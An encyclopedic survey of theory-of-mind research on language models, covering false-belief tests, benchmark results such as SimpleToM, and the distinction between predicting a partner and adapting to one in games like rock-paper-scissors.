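# Literal and functional theory of mind in language models

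## Theory of mind and the tests first used on language models

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to reason about how these shape what they do. The term comes from a 1978 paper by David Premack and Guy Woodruff on whether chimpanzees have this ability. Leslie (1994) describes it as predicting, explaining and interpreting what agents do in terms of their mental states. For decades, research on it focused mostly on children, autism and apes. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also given psychological tests for it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the models now pass many of them. Researchers disagree about what passing means. Much of the disagreement concerns the difference between literal theory of mind, which is predicting or reporting what another party does or thinks when someone asks, and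 functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behavior to that party.

### The false-belief test

The best-known test of theory of mind is a short story about two girls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child who has been watching where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket. The child knows the marble is in the box, so she has to set that knowledge aside and answer from what Sally knows. Leslie (2000) points out that to do this, the child needs to know both that Sally wants the marble and that Sally believes it is where she left it.

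The test works only if Sally's belief is false. If the marble had stayed in the basket, a child could say "basket" just because the marble is there, without considering what Sally believes. When her belief is false, the answer shows whether the child is going by her belief or by the marble's actual location. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, trace this reasoning to Daniel Dennett and other commentators on the chimpanzee paper.

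Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the first version in 1983. In their story, a boy named Maxi is at the playground when his mother moves his chocolate to another cupboard. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the original results: none of the three- to four-year-olds correctly pointed to the cupboard where Maxi would look, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Two years later, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the task for autistic children, replacing Maxi with Sally. Psychologists usually take a pass to show that a child understands that beliefs are separate from facts and guide people's actions even when they are wrong. Some also interpret the change at around age four as a radical shift in how children understand minds.

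Bloom and German thought researchers relied far too heavily on this one test. To pass it, a child has to follow two characters, remember both where the marble was and where it is now, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. Three-year-olds also fail a task that doesn't involve beliefs, in which someone photographs a scene, changes the scene, and asks what the photograph shows. So a three-year-old's wrong answer about Sally may have little to do with the child's ability to reason about beliefs.

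Their other objection, which bears more directly on language models, is that children act on what other people know long before they can pass the test. In a 1996 experiment by D. K. O'Neill, two-year-olds watched an attractive toy being placed on a high shelf while a parent was either in or out of the room. When the children later asked that parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture toward the shelf if the parent had been out of the room. The Sally-Anne test is too hard for children of this age, but they fitted their requests to what a particular person had seen, so they showed functional theory of mind before the literal kind.

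### From knowing to using, in people

Psychologists rarely worry about the opposite case, in which a person predicts others correctly and then ignores the prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) write in *Position*, a paper on how researchers test theory of mind in language models, that with humans "we take for granted" that someone who predicts correctly will also use the prediction. They attribute this to an expectation that a person reasons in the same way across different questions about one situation. That expectation seems fair. If a girl who likes Sally tells the experimenter that Sally will look in the basket, nobody would be surprised to hear the girl call out that the marble is in the box.

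There is less evidence than one might expect that test scores predict how children behave. Lying should show the link most clearly, because a lie works by creating a false belief. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, a study of cheating and lying at primary-school age, describes earlier findings as mixed, with growing support for the view that children who do better on theory-of-mind tasks lie more and lie better. But Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 Chinese children three times at intervals of about four months, starting when they were nearly four, and found that understanding who has access to which knowledge predicted how the children's lying developed, while understanding false beliefs did not.

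Theory-of-mind scores are also only weakly linked to ordinary social life. *Meta-Analysis of Theory of Mind and Peer Popularity* (2015), which covers 20 studies and 2,096 children, found a correlation of .19 between these scores and popularity. *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood*, by Imuta, Henry and colleagues, found the same correlation with helpful and kind behavior across 76 studies and 6,432 children. A correlation of that size accounts for less than 4% of the differences between children. These studies measure the use of theory of mind only indirectly, since a child may use a good understanding of other people for purposes other than being liked.

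*Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?*, by Wang, Ciranova and colleagues, starts from the observation that even healthy adults, who have little trouble with false-belief tests, do not always use their theory of mind. In a common experiment, a listener faces a grid of objects, some of which a barrier hides from the speaker. When the speaker asks for the top vase, listeners sometimes pick one that the speaker cannot see. People therefore usually apply what they understand about other minds, but not always. There is less reason to expect a machine to do so by default if it arrived at its test answers in a different way.

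### How language models came to pass

A language model is a large neural network that learns from text. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) describes two stages of training. In the first, the network learns the regularities of language by predicting missing words in enormous quantities of text from the web. This produces a base model, which can only continue a text. In the second stage, instruction tuning, people give feedback, for instance by ranking a model's possible answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the answers people prefer. Neither stage is intended to teach the model about beliefs, so any ability it shows on the Sally-Anne test is a by-product of this training.

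Testing such a model means sending it a text prompt with an instruction, then the story, then the question. In that 2023 study, Van Duijn and colleagues sent each question separately so that earlier exchanges could not help the model answer it. Base models do not follow instructions well, so the researchers gave them an unfinished sentence to complete ("Sally will look for the ball in the") instead of a question.

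In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski opened the debate by claiming that models had begun to pass such tests without being trained for them. For the version he published in 2024, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks by hand to guard against memorized answers, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Each task had eight scenarios, and a model had to get all eight right to solve it. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025). Kosinski argued that either theory of mind had emerged in language models by itself or the classic tests had never measured it.

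Language models later passed other tests, which Hu and colleagues list. Strachan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 performed at or above human level on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. Street and colleagues (2024) tested chains of the form "A thinks that B believes that C wants", and GPT-4 did better than adult humans on chains six levels deep. Van Duijn and colleagues (2023) compared eleven models with 73 children aged seven to ten. The instruction-tuned GPT models often did better than the children, while base models mostly could not solve the tasks. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning helps because it rewards cooperative communication that takes the listener into account.

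Researchers then tested models on altered versions of these stories. In one classic story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and believes there is chocolate inside. Tomer Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent, so that she can see the popcorn and no longer has a false belief. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, passed the original and failed the altered story. Shapira and colleagues (2024) tested models on a wide range of theory-of-mind tasks and found the same pattern of success on standard items and failure on altered ones. They attributed it to shallow heuristics, meaning that the models had learned which answer usually goes with this kind of story.

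GPT-3.5's failure on the transparent bag is hard to explain if the model was really working out what the character could see. But the model could have failed because it didn't understand transparent bags. *Understanding Large Language Models* points out that a system that learns about the world only through language has never seen one. Hu and colleagues (Ullman among them) also warn that altered items may test general reasoning more than theory of mind.

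They are just as cautious about tests that models pass, which they compare to the mirror test. In that test, an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead counts as recognizing itself if it reaches for the dot. An engineer could program a robot to lift its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but we would learn nothing about self-recognition in robots or children. In their view, researchers who credit models with theory of mind and those who deny it can both be right, because they are answering different questions. The first group mostly looks at whether models' answers match people's, while the second asks whether models reach their answers the way people do.

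Bloom and German held that failing the false-belief test reveals little about a young child or an ape, while a pass by a two-year-old or a chimpanzee would be an important finding. For a language model, passing is less informative than failing, because the Sally-Anne story and its solution are all over the web and so very likely in the training text. Newer models cope better with alterations like Ullman's, but this is also weak evidence of theory of mind. Hu and colleagues note that test items given to closed commercial models tend to be incorporated into later updates, so a model can look more sophisticated without any change in how it computes its answers.

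As of October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues write in their textbook that leading models match humans on a range of theory-of-mind tests. The three studies they cite date from 2023 and 2024, so they tested GPT-4 and its contemporaries, which are now several generations old. Models have done less well on harder written tests. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance on ExploreToM, a 2024 benchmark that uses a search program to make its stories difficult. Gong and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on three written benchmarks tended to fall as models reasoned at greater length, and that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did worse when made to reason harder. These models also have successors now, so the safest conclusion is that the classic stories no longer separate leading models from people, and that difficult new ones did so at least as late as the reasoning models of 2025.

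### Spectators and participants

Nearly all of these are spectator tests, in which the model answers questions about other people and takes no part in what happens to them. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* that this limits what the tests can measure. People mostly use theory of mind in situations where they are participants, and they use it for more than prediction, above all to plan what to do or say to change what someone else thinks or wants. A model may also predict Sally's search correctly just by associating where people look for things with where they last saw them, without understanding how her belief and desire together produce the search. This last objection is not strictly about spectator tests, since a participant could also do well by relying on associations. The first two objections are about the spectator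 format itself, so adding more stories, however carefully written, will not address them.

Economic games come closer to testing functional theory of mind, because the model has to make its own choices against an opponent. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, report that GPT-5, released in August 2025, adapted to increasingly sophisticated opponents and did better than human players. The failures reported in 2023 may therefore not apply to newer systems.

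There is no longer serious doubt that a language model can say where Sally will look, but it is unclear whether passing the test shows that the model uses what it knows about whoever it is dealing with, such as an opponent, a teammate or the user. This matters for human-model avoidance, the proposal to build advanced AI systems that contain no models of human minds or behavior, because the hazard behind it is a system that uses such models on the people around it. If language models that pass can only answer questions about Sally, their scores are poor evidence that this hazard has arrived. A language model that also uses the same knowledge to decide how to treat its user is already some way toward it.

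## The difference between predicting a partner and adapting to one

The terms literal and functional theory of mind come from an experiment in which Riemer and colleagues had open-source language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that always played Rock. The models predicted Rock after only a few rounds. Unexpectedly, they still chose Rock, Paper and Scissors about equally often, so they won only about a third of the rounds. In July 2025, at the machine-learning conference ICML, Riemer and colleagues presented definitions for separately measuring how well a model predicts its partner (literal theory of mind) and how well it acts on those predictions (functional theory of mind).

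### The definitions

Both definitions apply to a game of n rounds. In each round the agent and its partner choose an action, and the agent receives a reward. To measure literal theory of mind, researchers have the model predict the partner's actions and compare the predictions with what the partner did:

L = D( φ(a₁, …, aₙ), φ(â₁, …, âₙ) )

L is the literal loss, and lower is better. The partner's actual actions are a₁ to aₙ, the predicted ones are written with hats, and D is any measure of the distance between the two. The function φ (phi) translates the actions into whatever the researcher wants to compare. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, φ leaves the actions as they are, and D is the percentage of wrong predictions. But φ can also translate actions into the goal, intention or belief behind them. The definition therefore covers the Sally-Anne test, where a model shows literal theory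 of mind whether it reports what Sally believes or where she will look.

The measure of functional theory of mind ignores predictions and looks only at rewards:

R = (b₁ − r₁) + (b₂ − r₂) + … + (bₙ − rₙ)

Here r is what the agent earned in a round, and b is what it would have earned by playing the best response to this partner. R is the regret, which researchers usually divide by the number of rounds, n, to get the regret per round. An agent that plays perfectly against its partner has a regret of zero.

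The best response is the plan that earns the most over the whole game, which may not be the best move in each round if the partner reacts. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Riemer and colleagues used, two cooperators get 8 points each and two defectors get 5 each, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the partner plays tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the agent's previous move. Over 100 rounds, an agent that always defects earns 10 points once and 5 points in every other round, for a total of 505. If it cooperates until the last round and then defects, it earns 802. To achieve low regret against this partner, the agent therefore has to keep the partner cooperating as well as predict its next move.

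When a game is too complicated for anyone to know the best response, researchers can use total reward instead of regret. The best possible reward with a given partner is fixed, so a higher total reward means lower regret.

Riemer and colleagues connect the two measures with an imaginary player that knows the payoffs and always picks the action that would earn the most if the model's predictions were right. This player's regret comes only from errors in those predictions. If the model's own regret is far higher, the model is failing to act on what it can predict.

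### Rock-paper-scissors, worked through

A win scores 1 point, a tie 0, and a loss −1. Against a partner that always plays Rock, the best response is Paper, which scores 1 point every round. A model that plays each move equally often wins, ties and loses equally often, so it averages 0. Its regret is 1.0 per round, or 100 points over the game.

The trusting player's result depends on what the model predicts:

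| Predicted move | Trusting player's move | Result against Rock | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Paper | Win (+1) | 0 |
| Paper | Scissors | Loss (−1) | 2 |
| Scissors | Rock | Tie (0) | 1 |

If the model predicts correctly with probability p and its errors split evenly between Paper and Scissors, each error adds 1.5 points of regret on average, so the expected regret per round is 1.5(1 − p). At 97% accuracy, that is 0.045 per round, or 4.5 points over 100 rounds. With pure guessing (p = 1/3), it is 1.0 per round, the same as for choosing moves uniformly at random.

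The formula fits the published figures well. Llama-2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, predicted its partner's move 96.8% of the time, which gives the trusting player a shortfall of 0.048 per round, the figure Riemer and colleagues report. The model's actual shortfall was 0.971 per round. It played about as well as a player with no information about its partner, even though it had nearly all the information it needed to win.

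The table also shows why accuracy can be misleading even when a model acts on its predictions. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the trusting player loses 0.1 per round if the model's errors are all predictions of Scissors, but 0.2 if they are all predictions of Paper. Riemer and colleagues make the general point with research on systems that first predict and then optimize. These systems often do worse than systems trained on the final decision, because some prediction errors matter much more than others.

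Measuring regret against a single partner also can't show whether an agent adapts. An agent that always plays Paper has zero regret against a partner that always plays Rock, even if it has noticed nothing about that partner. Riemer and colleagues therefore picked the partner at random from three programs, one for each move. Any fixed move beats one of these programs, ties with another and loses to the third, so its average regret is 1.0 again. To do better, an agent has to adapt to the partner it is playing.

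They use this to check whether a game can test functional theory of mind. They take the best response to one randomly chosen partner, play it against another randomly chosen partner, and measure how much less it scores on average than the best response to the second partner. For rock-paper-scissors with these three programs, the difference is 1.0 per round. If the difference is zero, one strategy suits every partner, and the game fails the check even if it seems social.

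### Related distinctions

Some descriptions of theory of mind include both predicting what others will do and using those predictions. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) starts from the observation that humans and some other animals, especially great apes, can predict what another individual will do and take this into account in their own plans. Researchers who test language models have had to separate the two abilities, and they have not all done so in the same way.

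*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explicit from applied theory of mind. In one of its two-sentence stories, Mary takes a can of Pringles to the supermarket cashier, and only the reader knows that the chips are moldy. The explicit question is whether Mary is aware of the mold. The applied questions are whether she will pay or report the mold and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) defines the gap as accuracy on explicit questions minus accuracy on applied ones. It also reports both accuracies, because a gap near zero can mean that a model is good at both kinds of question or bad at both.

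This distinction comes from psychology. Saxena and colleagues link it to the contrast between declarative and procedural knowledge, roughly knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. They also cite clinical evidence that some people correctly identify what others believe but fail to use it when predicting what others will do. Psychologists usually assume that anyone who can do the first will also do the second.

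Predicting that Mary will pay is applied theory of mind, but by the definitions of Riemer and colleagues it is still literal, because the model only says what someone else will do. To get to functional theory of mind, the model needs something to do. Suppose it is a shopping assistant on Mary's phone and has information about the mold:

| What the system does | Explicit or applied? | Literal or functional? | Planning theory of mind? |
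|---|---|---|---|
| Says that Mary doesn't know about the mold | Explicit | Literal | No |
| Says that Mary will pay | Applied | Literal | No |
| Says that it was reasonable of Mary to pay | Applied | Neither | No |
| Warns Mary because she doesn't know | Neither | Functional | Not necessarily |
| Finds out what Mary knows and cares about, then chooses what to tell her so that she puts the can back | Neither | Functional | Yes |

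Judging whether Mary acted reasonably requires understanding what she knew, but it involves no prediction about her and doesn't affect how the system treats her.

The warning counts as functional only if it depends on what Mary knows. An assistant that warned every customer would protect her just as well. If warnings have no downside, one strategy suits every partner. The scenario becomes a real test once some customers already know about the mold (perhaps they are returning the can) and find the warning annoying.

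Planning theory of mind is more demanding. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as planning how to change other minds during an interaction, using a causal understanding of how beliefs and desires produce behavior. The paper contrasts this with associative theory of mind, which only links cues to behavior. For instance, an assistant could learn that customers tend to put things back when it mentions mold.

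In Moore and colleagues' persuasion task, planning requires finding out what the other person knows and wants, then working out which information would change that person's choice. A system can be good at only one of these. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, did well against a programmed target when it could see the target's knowledge and values, but no better than chance when it had to ask about them. Functional theory of mind, by contrast, is defined by results, so if Mary puts the can back, regret is low whether the assistant reasoned about her or recited a warning that usually works. Moore and colleagues likewise note that persuasion in general can succeed through rhetoric or sheer quantity of information.

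Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, divide reasoning about other minds into two steps. A system must first decide whether to consider other minds, and how deeply, before it can work out what they believe. At the shallowest level, an agent thinks only about its own actions. At the next, it considers what its partner will do, and at the one after that, it considers what the partner expects of it. A system can go wrong by considering minds when the task doesn't call for it, by failing to consider them when it does, or by considering them and drawing the wrong conclusion.

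Reasoning more deeply about a partner's mind is not always better. Wagner and colleagues note that people who cooperate can often manage with little thought about each other's minds because they follow shared norms. Deeper reasoning helps in competition, but it takes time and effort, and in a cooperative setting it can make an agent suspect harm where there is none.

They argue that written benchmarks test almost only the inference, because the question already shows that mental states are relevant. To check this, they asked models how many levels of belief each question in two difficult benchmarks required. GPT-3.5 struggled, GPT-4o-mini did well, and GPT-4o was almost always right.

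The question "Is she aware of the mold?" cues the model to consider what Mary knows, but asking whether she will pay gives no such cue. If a model answers that she will report the mold, it may have failed to consider her point of view, or it may have considered it and reasoned badly. We can't tell which from the answer alone. The shopping assistant has even less of a cue, because nobody has asked it about Mary at all.

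In rock-paper-scissors, at least part of the models' trouble lay in choosing the right reply to a known move. When Riemer and colleagues put the partner's actual next move into the prompt, Llama-3 70B, a 2024 model, still played worse than a simple learning program. The rock-paper-scissors result therefore can't be explained only by models failing to think about their partner unless a prompt told them to.

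Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations for why models fail to apply knowledge. A model may lack some of the reasoning it needs, or it may have the relevant knowledge but not use it reliably under ordinary prompting. These explanations are hard to tell apart because help that improves a model's performance may have supplied the missing reasoning, and a model that keeps failing might have succeeded with a different kind of help.

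Recent work has also begun to use the terms differently. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark in which agents carry out joint tasks, stays close to the original meaning. It measures literal theory of mind by answers to questions about beliefs, and functional theory of mind by success at the task. *DialToM* (2026) adopts both terms and quotes the original definitions, but its functional part has models forecast how a dialogue will continue, which is literal theory of mind by those definitions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* treats the literal-functional split as a case of a broader "knowing-doing gap" in language models. That is a fair description of the rock-paper-scissors result, but it also fits the split between explicit and applied theory of mind, so it doesn't distinguish one split from the other.

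### What regret can and cannot show

Low regret does not show that an agent understands what its partner believes or wants. For comparison, Riemer and colleagues wrote a small program that keeps tables. One table counts which move the partner makes after each possible previous round, and another records how much reward the program's own moves have earned. The tables do not represent beliefs or desires, but the program predicted the partner's move 97.4% of the time, with a regret of 0.083 per round, far better than any of the language models in their first experiment.

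The task doesn't require even the tables. A player could keep no record of its partner and simply repeat its move after a win and otherwise switch to the next move in a fixed order. Against a partner that never changes, this player finds the winning move by the third round and loses at most 3 points in the whole game. Against a partner that alternated between Rock and Paper, it would do no better than choosing moves uniformly at random. Varied partners are therefore a better test than predictable ones because they make shortcuts harder to find, though they can't rule them out.

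Riemer and colleagues use "theory of mind" to describe behavior, so they don't require a system to have an explicit model of its partner. They think an ability should be defined by the problem it solves, leaving open how a system solves it. They argue that requiring a partner model would make sense only if some behavior were impossible without one. In reinforcement learning (training by reward), systems with and without such models can in principle produce the same behaviors. They apply the same reasoning to prediction, since a model can predict a partner perfectly from something that only correlates with what the partner is considering.

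Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, takes nearly the opposite view. Cuzzolin defines theory of mind as a process that produces a model of an agent or class of agents. Given a situation, the model produces "insights" about the agent, such as its intention, likely next decision or emotional state. Cuzzolin wants the system to explain behavior as well as predict it, and to keep updating its models with experience.

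The two definitions can rank the same systems in opposite order. The player that keeps its move after a win has excellent functional theory of mind against a one-move partner, but it has no theory of mind by Cuzzolin's definition. A language model that explains its partner perfectly and then plays at random could come close to satisfying Cuzzolin's definition, yet it would have a regret of 1.0. The hazard that motivates avoiding human models involves both a model of a person and behavior that depends on that model, so neither definition is enough to detect the hazard.

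This disagreement resembles the one that Hu and colleagues describe, over whether models should match people's answers or the way people reach them. In their multiplication analogy, a system that looks up every product in a table gives the same answers as someone who calculates them. Whether the system has learned to multiply depends on whether you care about the answers or the method.

They favor testing the method, partly because nobody could list all the behaviors that theory of mind makes possible. A practical test changes the situation but keeps the principle. One benchmark they recommend shows a system an agent saving effort by crossing a bridge, then checks whether the system expects the agent to save effort by going through a hole in a barrier.

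Regret compares an agent's play with the best possible play, not with people's answers or the methods they use to reach them. People often fall short of the best play too, so high regret doesn't by itself show that a model is less capable than a person. Hu and colleagues' approach would still improve the game experiments. A researcher could let a model learn what a partner wants in one game and then measure its regret with the same partner in another. An understanding of the partner's aims would carry over to the second game, where a table of past moves would be useless.

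High regret can also mislead, because it measures ability only if the agent is trying to earn as many points as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent might predict perfectly that its partner will always cooperate, and still cooperate out of kindness. It then earns 8 points per round when it could have earned 10 by defecting, and this regret of 2 makes it look incapable. This is a serious concern for language models, because developers train them to be helpful and earlier research suggested that they may be biased toward altruism.

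Riemer and colleagues tested several kinds of game partly to check whether models lose points out of kindness to their partner. In the battle of the sexes, each player prefers a different option, but both score only if they choose the same one. A selfish player and a generous one should therefore both match a partner who always makes the same choice. Mistral's open model Mixtral 8x7B predicted its partner's choice 97% of the time in this game and still lost about 2 points per round, which kindness doesn't explain. Kindness also doesn't explain why a model would play all three moves equally often in rock-paper-scissors against a partner who always plays Rock, since a player who wanted the partner to win would always play Scissors. The researchers also stressed in the prompt that the model should maximize its reward, which helped but didn't change the overall pattern. The prisoner's dilemma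 results remain harder to interpret than the others.

### Objections and replies

Riemer and colleagues say the most prominent objection is that the models may have been right to mix their moves. Choosing each move at random with equal probability is the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, meaning that if both players do it, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. This strategy averages a score of 0 against any opponent. Many researchers who train several agents together aim for this kind of play because nobody can exploit it.

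Riemer and colleagues agree that equilibrium play is ideal when every participant is an AI system. But language models mostly deal with people, who don't play optimally, and a strategy designed for the worst case gives up many points against an ordinary partner. There is little reason for caution against a partner that has played Rock 50 times in a row, because a player can choose Paper and go back to mixing moves if the partner changes, losing a few points.

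The objection is right that a system that adapts well to people can also exploit them. Riemer and colleagues expect people to want adaptation from a collaborator and object to it in an adversary. They support guardrails for adversarial cases and see them as another reason to measure functional theory of mind. Low regret is desirable only if the agent's reward is one its partner would want it to have.

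Another objection is that prediction is enough when a person makes the decision. An analyst who wants to know how a rival company will respond to a price cut needs a good forecast and may not want the system to act on it. Riemer and colleagues concede that literal theory of mind can be sufficient here. They add that people decide how much to delegate based on how reliably they expect a system to act, and that prediction scores are a poor guide to how reliably it will. Even an adviser is usually more useful if it can recommend an action. This reply is convincing for systems that book, buy or negotiate, but less so for those that only forecast.

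Another objection is that a little training on these games would teach a model to play Paper against Rock, as the table-keeping program shows. Riemer and colleagues don't dispute this, but they answer that the failure would still show that good prediction doesn't guarantee good play. The companies that run prominent chatbots also don't retrain them for each user, partly because of hardware limits and partly because it is hard to keep training a model reliably. A chatbot therefore has to adapt to a new person from the conversation alone, and the games test that ability in a very simple form.

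The last complaint is about the paper's title, which calls theory-of-mind benchmarks "broken". There are many ways to measure literal theory of mind, so functional theory of mind could be seen as just one more thing for a thorough evaluation to test. The researchers defend the word because functional ability is what matters once a system can act, and because relying on literal scores could be dangerously misleading. "Incomplete" would be more accurate, given what they concede about forecasting, but their results do show that prediction scores can mislead in either direction. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, had a regret of only 0.074 against one-move partners in rock-paper-scissors, slightly better than the table-keeping program. It predicted their moves only 64% of the time, so a benchmark that scored only its predictions would have underrated it.

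## Written stories that ask about beliefs and then about behavior

Models can fail to use what they know about someone even when they only have to answer questions about a story. Much of the evidence comes from SimpleToM, the benchmark with Mary and the moldy Pringles. Gu and colleagues follow every story with the same three questions, about mental state, behavior and judgment. In Mary's story, all three answers depend on her not knowing about the mold, so a model that gets the first question right has the information it needs to answer the other two.

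### Three questions about one can of Pringles

SimpleToM has 1,147 stories, each two sentences long. The first sentence gives a fact, and in the second someone acts without knowing it. The stories cover ten everyday situations, including second-hand sales, locked phones, opaque bags and the back rooms of restaurants. They don't mention that the person is unaware of the fact, so the reader has to infer it from everyday knowledge, such as that people can't see through a Pringles can. Some older benchmarks include phrases such as "Mei does not notice", which let a model answer correctly just by matching words.

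Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50%. Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, and these are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Version from | Mental state | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2023 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 98.3 | 64.4 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
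| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

Every model here except GPT-3.5 nearly always answers correctly that the character is unaware. The same models often predict that she will report the mold anyway, and most of them usually answer that she was unreasonable to pay. GPT-4o does no better than random guessing on the behavior questions.

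Newer models were not reliably better. OpenAI's o1-preview did far better than the finished o1, which came out three months later, and also better than GPT-5. Setting o1 to reason harder raised its scores by only about a point. DeepSeek-R1 had the best judgment score but was still wrong about a third of the time. The newest model in the table is GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, so these figures describe models up to the summer of 2025.

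Gu and colleagues also asked people 150 questions from 50 of the stories, and they stayed fairly accurate on all three kinds of question. The comparison slightly favors people, because the benchmark includes only stories that three crowd workers had all approved. But the workers checked only whether the character would know the hidden fact and how it would change her next action, not whether that action was reasonable, so the screening doesn't explain why people did well on judgment.

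### Worse than guessing

Random guessing about whether Mary acted reasonably would be right about half the time. Claude 3 Opus was right 9.6% of the time, calling the character's action unreasonable in about nine stories out of ten, so its errors were systematic. The model probably bases its answer on everything in the story, including facts the character doesn't know. Buying moldy chips is unreasonable for anyone who knows about the mold, but Mary doesn't. A three-year-old who says that Sally will look in the box makes much the same mistake.

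A bias toward negative answers could also explain these results, because the character is always unaware and the action is always reasonable. A model with this bias would choose "not aware" and "not reasonable", so it would score very high on the mental-state questions and very low on the judgment questions without considering the character's mental state.

This explanation doesn't fit the larger models well. Gu and colleagues tried several other wordings of the judgment question. Some asked whether it was wrong of the character to act as she did, which makes the negative answer correct. Others offered "irresponsible" as the alternative to "reasonable". GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B scored 30% or lower on all of these wordings.

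The worry holds for small models. Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% on mental states, while the 3B version scored 62.1%, yet the smaller model probably doesn't understand people better. Llama-3.1-8B was evidently guessing, despite its unusually high judgment score of 54.6%. It predicted the behavior wrongly and then judged it correctly in 33% of stories, and did the reverse in 17%. If its two answers were unrelated, those figures would be about 34% and 17%.

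Gu and colleagues left out stories in which the character does know, following the usual reasoning behind false-belief tests. That reasoning is correct for any single question, but a few such stories would have helped detect a model that always answers "not aware." If Mary's chips had come in a transparent bag, for example, that answer would have been wrong.

Some of the official answers are also debatable. In one story, William has an infected spider bite on his stomach, and a coworker invites him to a beach volleyball tournament and expects him to accept enthusiastically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged that expectation unreasonable whether or not the coworker knew about the bite, since William might have had other reasons to decline. That answer is defensible, but cases like this can't explain a score of 9.6%, because some of the same models scored above 90% on judgment once they had enough help.

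### What closes the gap

The most effective single form of help for behavior prediction was including the awareness question and the model's own answer to it in the prompt before asking what Mary will do. This reminder raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behavior score from 67.0% to 96.9% and its judgment score from 24.9% to 84.1%. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B gained more than 30 points on behavior, but their judgment scores stayed below 50%. GPT-3.5 gained less than 5 points on behavior. It usually gets the awareness question wrong, so the reminder mostly repeated its mistake.

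Telling the models to think step by step helped much less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 77.2% on behavior, Llama-3.1-405B got slightly worse, and none of the three reached 40% on judgment. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbor sees her carrying the toolbox toward the community garden. GPT-4o wrote that the snake is dangerous and the neighbor would put safety first, and predicted that the neighbor would call animal control. Its answer didn't address whether the neighbor knew about the snake. When the prompt also included an instruction to think carefully about what each person is aware of, GPT-4o wrote that the neighbor didn't know about the snake, and predicted that the neighbor would offer to carry the toolbox.

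Gu and colleagues tried this hint with and without step-by-step reasoning, so it is possible to see roughly what each contributes. These are GPT-4o's scores:

| Help | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Hint about awareness, immediate answer | 68.6 | 20.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no hint | 62.8 | 39.2 |
| Hint and step-by-step reasoning | 87.4 | 86.7 |
| Reminder of its own answer, immediate answer | 82.8 | 42.2 |
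| Reminder, hint and step-by-step reasoning | 93.5 | 94.7 |

On judgment, the hint alone adds 5 points and reasoning alone adds 24, but together they add 71. GPT-4o seems to have needed both a pointer to the character's knowledge and a chance to reason about what followed from it. This fits Wagner and colleagues' distinction between deciding to consider other minds and reasoning correctly about them. The comparison is imperfect because the hint was in the general instructions in one case and after the question in the other.

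How the stories were written supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o was one of the four models that wrote them, and its instructions stated that the character didn't know the hidden fact. With those instructions, it could write "pay for the chips" as the next step, but it got half the behavior questions wrong when it had to work out for itself that the character's ignorance mattered.

Models predicted behavior well without help in one group of the benchmark's stories, in which someone sells a health product and keeps quiet about its flaws. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models more alert when health is involved. But their example opens with a sports therapist who knows a cream contains a banned substance and recommends it to an athlete anyway, to earn a commission. A story about someone hiding a fact strongly implies that the other person doesn't know it, which may explain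 the better scores just as well. Models still judged it unreasonable for the athlete to buy the cream.

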